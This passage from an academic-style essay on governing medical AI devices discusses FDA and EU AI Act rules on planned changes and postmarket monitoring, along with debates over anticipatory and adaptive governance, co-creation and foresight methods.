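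Some variation is useful, though. The London screening services would have been worse off if their software had kept the original threshold. The FDA asks makers to explain which local conditions justify a local change and to describe site-specific modifications in the labelling. This makes variation visible but no easier to test. For most products, a maker could reduce the problem by pooling what it learns, testing one new version and releasing it everywhere, allowing local adjustments only within limits it has already tested.

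Nicholson Price argued in 2026 that errors often go unnoticed, or that people who notice them do not share what they know. This is the most damaging objection to a system that relies on manufacturers, because they cannot correct faults they never hear about. A doctor may find a missed cancer years later and have no reason to connect it with the software. The FDA recognizes part of the problem, since it asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

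The most promising reply is to measure performance regularly instead of waiting for complaints. In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI-enabled devices perform in practice. A legal article on Mondaq suggested that a company could describe automated alerts for data drift combined with periodic review by radiologists.

The FDA took up monitoring again in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use models able to generate text, images or other content. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary for a law firm's blog, that the ideas for postmarket monitoring include repeating standard tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of a device's output. Such checks can find errors that no one has reported, but for hospitals to learn from each other's findings, someone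 would also have to collect and share the results.

According to Lenz, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would go further than Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen, who wanted to add monitoring to premarket review. It would leave patients less protected if the monitoring were weak. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA says the paper does not change its policy.

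The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments. In late October 2026, the society reported in *This Week at FDA* that a senator had released draft legislation to give the agency new authority over AI.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted a similar idea in its AI Act of 2024. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system, a class that includes many medical devices, must normally put it through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This exemption is written specifically for continuing learning, while the American law covers planned changes to devices in general. Device makers must still follow the EU's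 separate medical device rules, under which some changes need their own approval.

The Act as adopted would apply its high-risk requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these requirements, including the rule on planned changes, would no longer apply to them directly.

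## Anticipation: early rules, foresight and participation, 2022 to 2026

The planned-change rules in the United States and the EU rely on manufacturers to foresee what will happen to their own products. Anticipatory governance extends foresight to a whole technology and involves people other than its makers. David Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston and colleagues developed anticipatory governance for nanotechnology at an Arizona State University research centre.

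Blasimme and Vayena called their framework adaptive governance. In papers from 2024 and 2025, written with Constantin Landers, they present their proposals as responsible innovation rather than anticipatory governance, though several fit Guston's definition of the latter.

### Foresight, engagement and integration

Foresight, in Guston's sense, means setting out several plausible futures for people to discuss, without predicting which will happen. The Arizona centre held a workshop with a laboratory developing a table-top device to find early signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva. Guston reports that the workshop led the researchers to change the focus of their work.

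Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. In 2008 the centre organized a forum at six sites across the United States, where lay citizens deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston thought their judgments were discerning, but acknowledged concerns about the forum's online part and about how much such events demand of citizens.

In integration, social scientists work closely with scientists and engineers during the research. One project trained ten doctoral students for this and coordinated twenty laboratory studies in North America, Europe and East Asia. As a result, the scientists typically reflected more on their work and changed some of their practices.

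Guston argues that the three activities depend on one another, since citizens need possible futures to discuss, and their values influence a technology only if someone brings those values into the laboratory. The evidence comes from the centre's own account and concerns what researchers thought and did. It doesn't show that anyone avoided a harm.

Adaptive governance differs from anticipatory governance mainly in its timing. Boyd and colleagues (2015), in *Anticipatory governance for social-ecological resilience*, associate adaptive governance with flexible responses to environmental crises. An anticipatory approach to the slide-reading device from the 2018 article would involve asking pathologists and patients, before the device was built, what a clinic without genetic testing should do with a prediction it cannot check. An adaptive approach would involve monitoring the device in use and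 revising the rules as errors came to light.

*Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to influence early on, when people know least about its consequences. By the time they know more, it may be too entrenched to change.

### Blasimme's call for early rules

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Blasimme told Healthcare IT News, in *The EU grapples with the ethics of AI in healthcare*, that there were "grey areas" because health AI fell between medical device law and the planned Act, and that companies needed more guidance on how the standards would develop. AI products were already entering the market, and Blasimme wanted rules as soon as possible, "before it's too late".

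Blasimme also discussed an algorithm that Greek officials had used during the pandemic to decide which arriving travellers needed an additional COVID test. Blasimme said that the same technology could be repurposed for surveillance, and that people might not be used to being screened invisibly. This is a modest kind of foresight, based on how someone might next use an existing tool.

The call for early rules is in tension with the premise of systemic oversight. Vayena and Blasimme had based that framework on the difficulty of knowing which data researchers would use, and for what. Landers (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Enabling Responsible Digital Health Innovation*, calls emerging technologies such as AI "hard to predict and thus regulate". Andrea G Rodríguez of the European Policy Centre, a think tank, similarly told Healthcare IT News that nobody knew how far the rules then being drafted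 would apply to the AI of 2024 or 2025.

The two positions are compatible if the early rules are mainly about procedure. A legislature can decide who must monitor a product, who may suspend its use and when to review the rules, without knowing what the product will be able to do. Rules that name particular techniques or set numerical limits are likely to go out of date sooner. Blasimme did not draw this distinction in the interview, but the six principles of systemic oversight are procedural in this sense.

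Legislating early did not permanently remove the grey area, because the Commission later proposed to stop directly applying most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to medical devices. A company that planned a product around the 2024 rules would have learned by the end of 2025 that they might change.

### What 46 people in Swiss digital health proposed

In *Sync fast and solve things*, Landers, Blasimme and Vayena (2024) asked people working in Swiss digital health how to make innovation responsible. Between December 2021 and April 2022, 46 participants built a shared mind map on an online whiteboard. A moderator introduced the map to each participant on a video call and asked for comments on trends, the people and organizations involved, obstacles and success factors, and ethical risks. Participants could return later to add notes or reply to other people's. They produced more than 1,500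 notes and other items in over 100 sessions. The researchers stopped when no new themes appeared, then sorted the material into three groups of practices.

One group was inclusive co-creation, in which patients, citizens and regulators help shape a product from the start, including its business model and data handling. Participants wanted everyone involved to agree on a vision for digital health, with a roadmap and measurable targets. They suggested universities as neutral brokers between start-ups and drug companies.

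Under responsive regulation, innovators would talk informally with regulators long before applying for approval. A regulator could point out a likely bias while it was still easy to correct, and would have time to learn about the technology. For very new products, participants suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under close supervision while the regulator tries out ways of overseeing it. They also favoured non-binding codes and self-regulation where no specific law existed, partly because regulators could not cope with every unregulated health product. They said that some innovators, deliberately or without realizing it, avoid classifying a product as a medical device because the rules are so complex.

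Value-driven innovation covered practices for companies and their investors. These included ethics training for founders and developers, and venture capital funds that reward responsible start-ups.

Sandboxes, early talks with regulators and co-creation at the design stage fit Guston's definition, because they are meant to influence a product while its makers can still change it. Self-regulation fits less well, since a company can follow a code without consulting anyone or considering the future.

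A study of this kind can bring out practical ideas and the reasons experienced people give for them, but it cannot measure how widely others share those ideas. Sixty percent of the participants came through referrals, which tend to bring in people who already know one another. Participants also read each other's notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answer from 46 people questioned separately. Landers and colleagues say that the results are not meant to be fully representative and may not apply outside Switzerland, and that the study would have benefited from more patients and healthcare practitioners.

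They also did not test whether any of the practices work, leaving that to future research. Yet they claim in the abstract to show how these practices can ensure that innovation is neither held back by too much regulation nor unethical in its results. The study can't support that claim. They are more careful in their discussion, noting that badly designed sandboxes can violate the principle of equal treatment and that self-regulation needs a capable regulator behind it. The managers of the pandemic partnerships described earlier gave public information a low priority, which illustrates why such caution is needed.

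### The missing clinicians

Nickel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the Swiss sample had not included healthcare practitioners as a group. Blasimme, Landers and Vayena (2025), in *Fostering inclusive co-creation in digital health*, agreed that practitioners should have been included. They explained that the pandemic was taking up much of practitioners' time when the study began, and that few had shown interest. Six participants were fully trained doctors, some still practising, but they took part in other roles, such as business leader or regulatory specialist. The participants had classed practitioners as "implementers & end-users" instead of innovators.

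The 2025 article is a short comment with no new data. Blasimme and colleagues suggest that practitioners may lack the motivation or incentives to take part in co-creation. They cite their roadmap for Switzerland, which gives healthcare specialists a key role in testing, monitoring and customizing digital tools. They think sandboxes could give a voice to people whom developers and regulators usually leave at the margins. But they say it "remains to be seen" how practitioners can be meaningfully engaged, and that co-creation also depends on addressing structural injustice.

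This is a serious gap for medical AI, because clinicians are well placed to notice when a product flags too many patients or suits a local clinic badly. If they had no time for an online exercise, they are unlikely to have time for a sandbox unless someone pays for their time. Patients who are ill or work irregular hours have the same difficulty. Without paid time, co-creation could give most influence to companies and professional representatives, who attend such meetings as part of their jobs.

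### Can anyone anticipate the future?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objects to anticipatory governance itself. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he accepts that institutions should prepare for accidents. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power plant because versions of such events have happened before. Nordmann thinks anticipating a world transformed by a new technology is different, because the people living in it will have changed too, and we would be judging their lives by our values. He thinks trying to anticipate such a world also encourages the illusion that experts can control history, which is partly a product of accident and politics.

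Nordmann adds that people who focus too much on possible futures may miss what is already happening. Fracking, an old idea, surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the latest science and technology to determine the future energy mix. Nordmann prefers vigilance, adaptive institutions and tracking the consequences of decisions as they appear.

Urueña replies that this is too narrow a view of anticipation, and distinguishes four kinds. In predictive exercises, people try to establish what will happen. In strategic ones, they choose a future to reach or avoid and work out what to do now. In exploratory ones, they compare several futures, and in critical ones, they examine the promises being made about a technology, who makes them and whose interests they serve. Urueña argues that Nordmann's criticism applies to prediction, which anticipatory governance also rejects,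 and that Nordmann approves of some critical exercises under other names. But Urueña concedes that strategic exercises can create an illusion of control, and that much depends on how they are run.

The reply only partly succeeds. Nordmann had already considered the defence that anticipation seeks plausible futures rather than predictions, and denied that we need even tentative knowledge of the future. Urueña's case for critical exercises is stronger, but it is theoretical, without evidence that taking part makes people less confident that they can control events.

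Most of what Blasimme and co-authors propose withstands the objection, because a sandbox tests a product that exists and hospitals already have experience of biased data and unsuitable thresholds. The shared vision that the Swiss participants wanted is more vulnerable to it, because a roadmap with measurable targets is a strategic exercise. Targets for how many hospitals adopt a tool, for instance, could keep everyone working towards a future that no longer looks desirable.

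Nordmann's point about attention also applies to the early debate on medical AI, which concentrated on adaptive algorithms when the products on sale were locked. But the change control plans that came out of that debate are also useful for locked software.

### The costs of acting early

In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) offer a detailed foresight method for hospitals and regulatory agencies. Reviewers first describe an AI system and assign it to one or more of three horizons, according to how common such systems are, how closely humans supervise them, how well existing rules fit and how visible the risks are. They then test their planned safeguards against three scenarios: regulation keeps up with AI, regulation differs widely from place to place, or serious accidents lead to a clampdown. They also look for deeper causes of a problem, such as purchasing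 criteria that reward speed. Finally, they record who is responsible for what and the conditions for suspending the system.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a tool that monitors patients' symptoms between visits, sends them messages and decides how urgently they need care, without routine review by a clinician. They would require the health system to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, set thresholds for referring them to a human, and let them ask for human review. Blasimme and colleagues do not discuss AI of this kind in their 2025 comment. Yang and colleagues' longest-term horizon includes an AI agent that reads and prioritizes scans before a radiologist sees them. Yet they also cite a 2018 trial of an autonomous system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease in primary care, so the boundary between present and future is less clear than the three horizons suggest.

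Yang and colleagues acknowledge that large academic hospitals and technology companies can more easily afford local validation and detailed records than community hospitals and new developers can. The requirements could therefore become a barrier to entry that reduces competition without making care safer. They also acknowledge that rules written for future systems may be premature for present ones, and that the paperwork may take staff away from patients. They have not validated the framework. They also developed it without interviewing or formally consulting patients, clinicians or regulators, so by Guston's definition it has foresight but still lacks public engagement.

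Planned revision, the core of adaptive governance, could reduce some of these costs. A regulator could give each early requirement an expiry date and renew it only if it had helped hospitals find problems they would otherwise have missed. The regulator could also apply the requirements to the riskiest products first and exempt small hospitals from some record-keeping until the first review.

Small hospitals would still produce little evidence for that review. A screening service that examines 5,000 women a year would find about 40 cancers annually at the London deployment's rate of 0.8%. It would need almost ten years to reach the 385 cases in the earlier calculation of sensitivity. Ten such services could pool their results and reach that number in about a year, but someone would have to fund and run the pooling.

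Revision also helps less when an early rule is too strict. If the rule keeps a product out of hospitals, nobody collects the evidence that would show it was safe, and a small developer may close before the review. A sandbox could supply some of that evidence if the developer can afford to take part. When a rule is too weak, a review may prevent further harm, but it comes too late for a patient whose cancer the software missed.

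Some harms may also develop without causing an incident that a hospital would report. Yang and colleagues mention clinicians who come to rely too much on AI, and patients whose trust in their care changes as software handles more of the communication. A scheduled review will miss such changes unless someone has measured them. Foresight is useful here even if its scenarios turn out to be wrong. If a hospital expects a triage tool to make it harder for patients to reach a nurse, it can record how long they wait before the tool is introduced and compare that with later waits.
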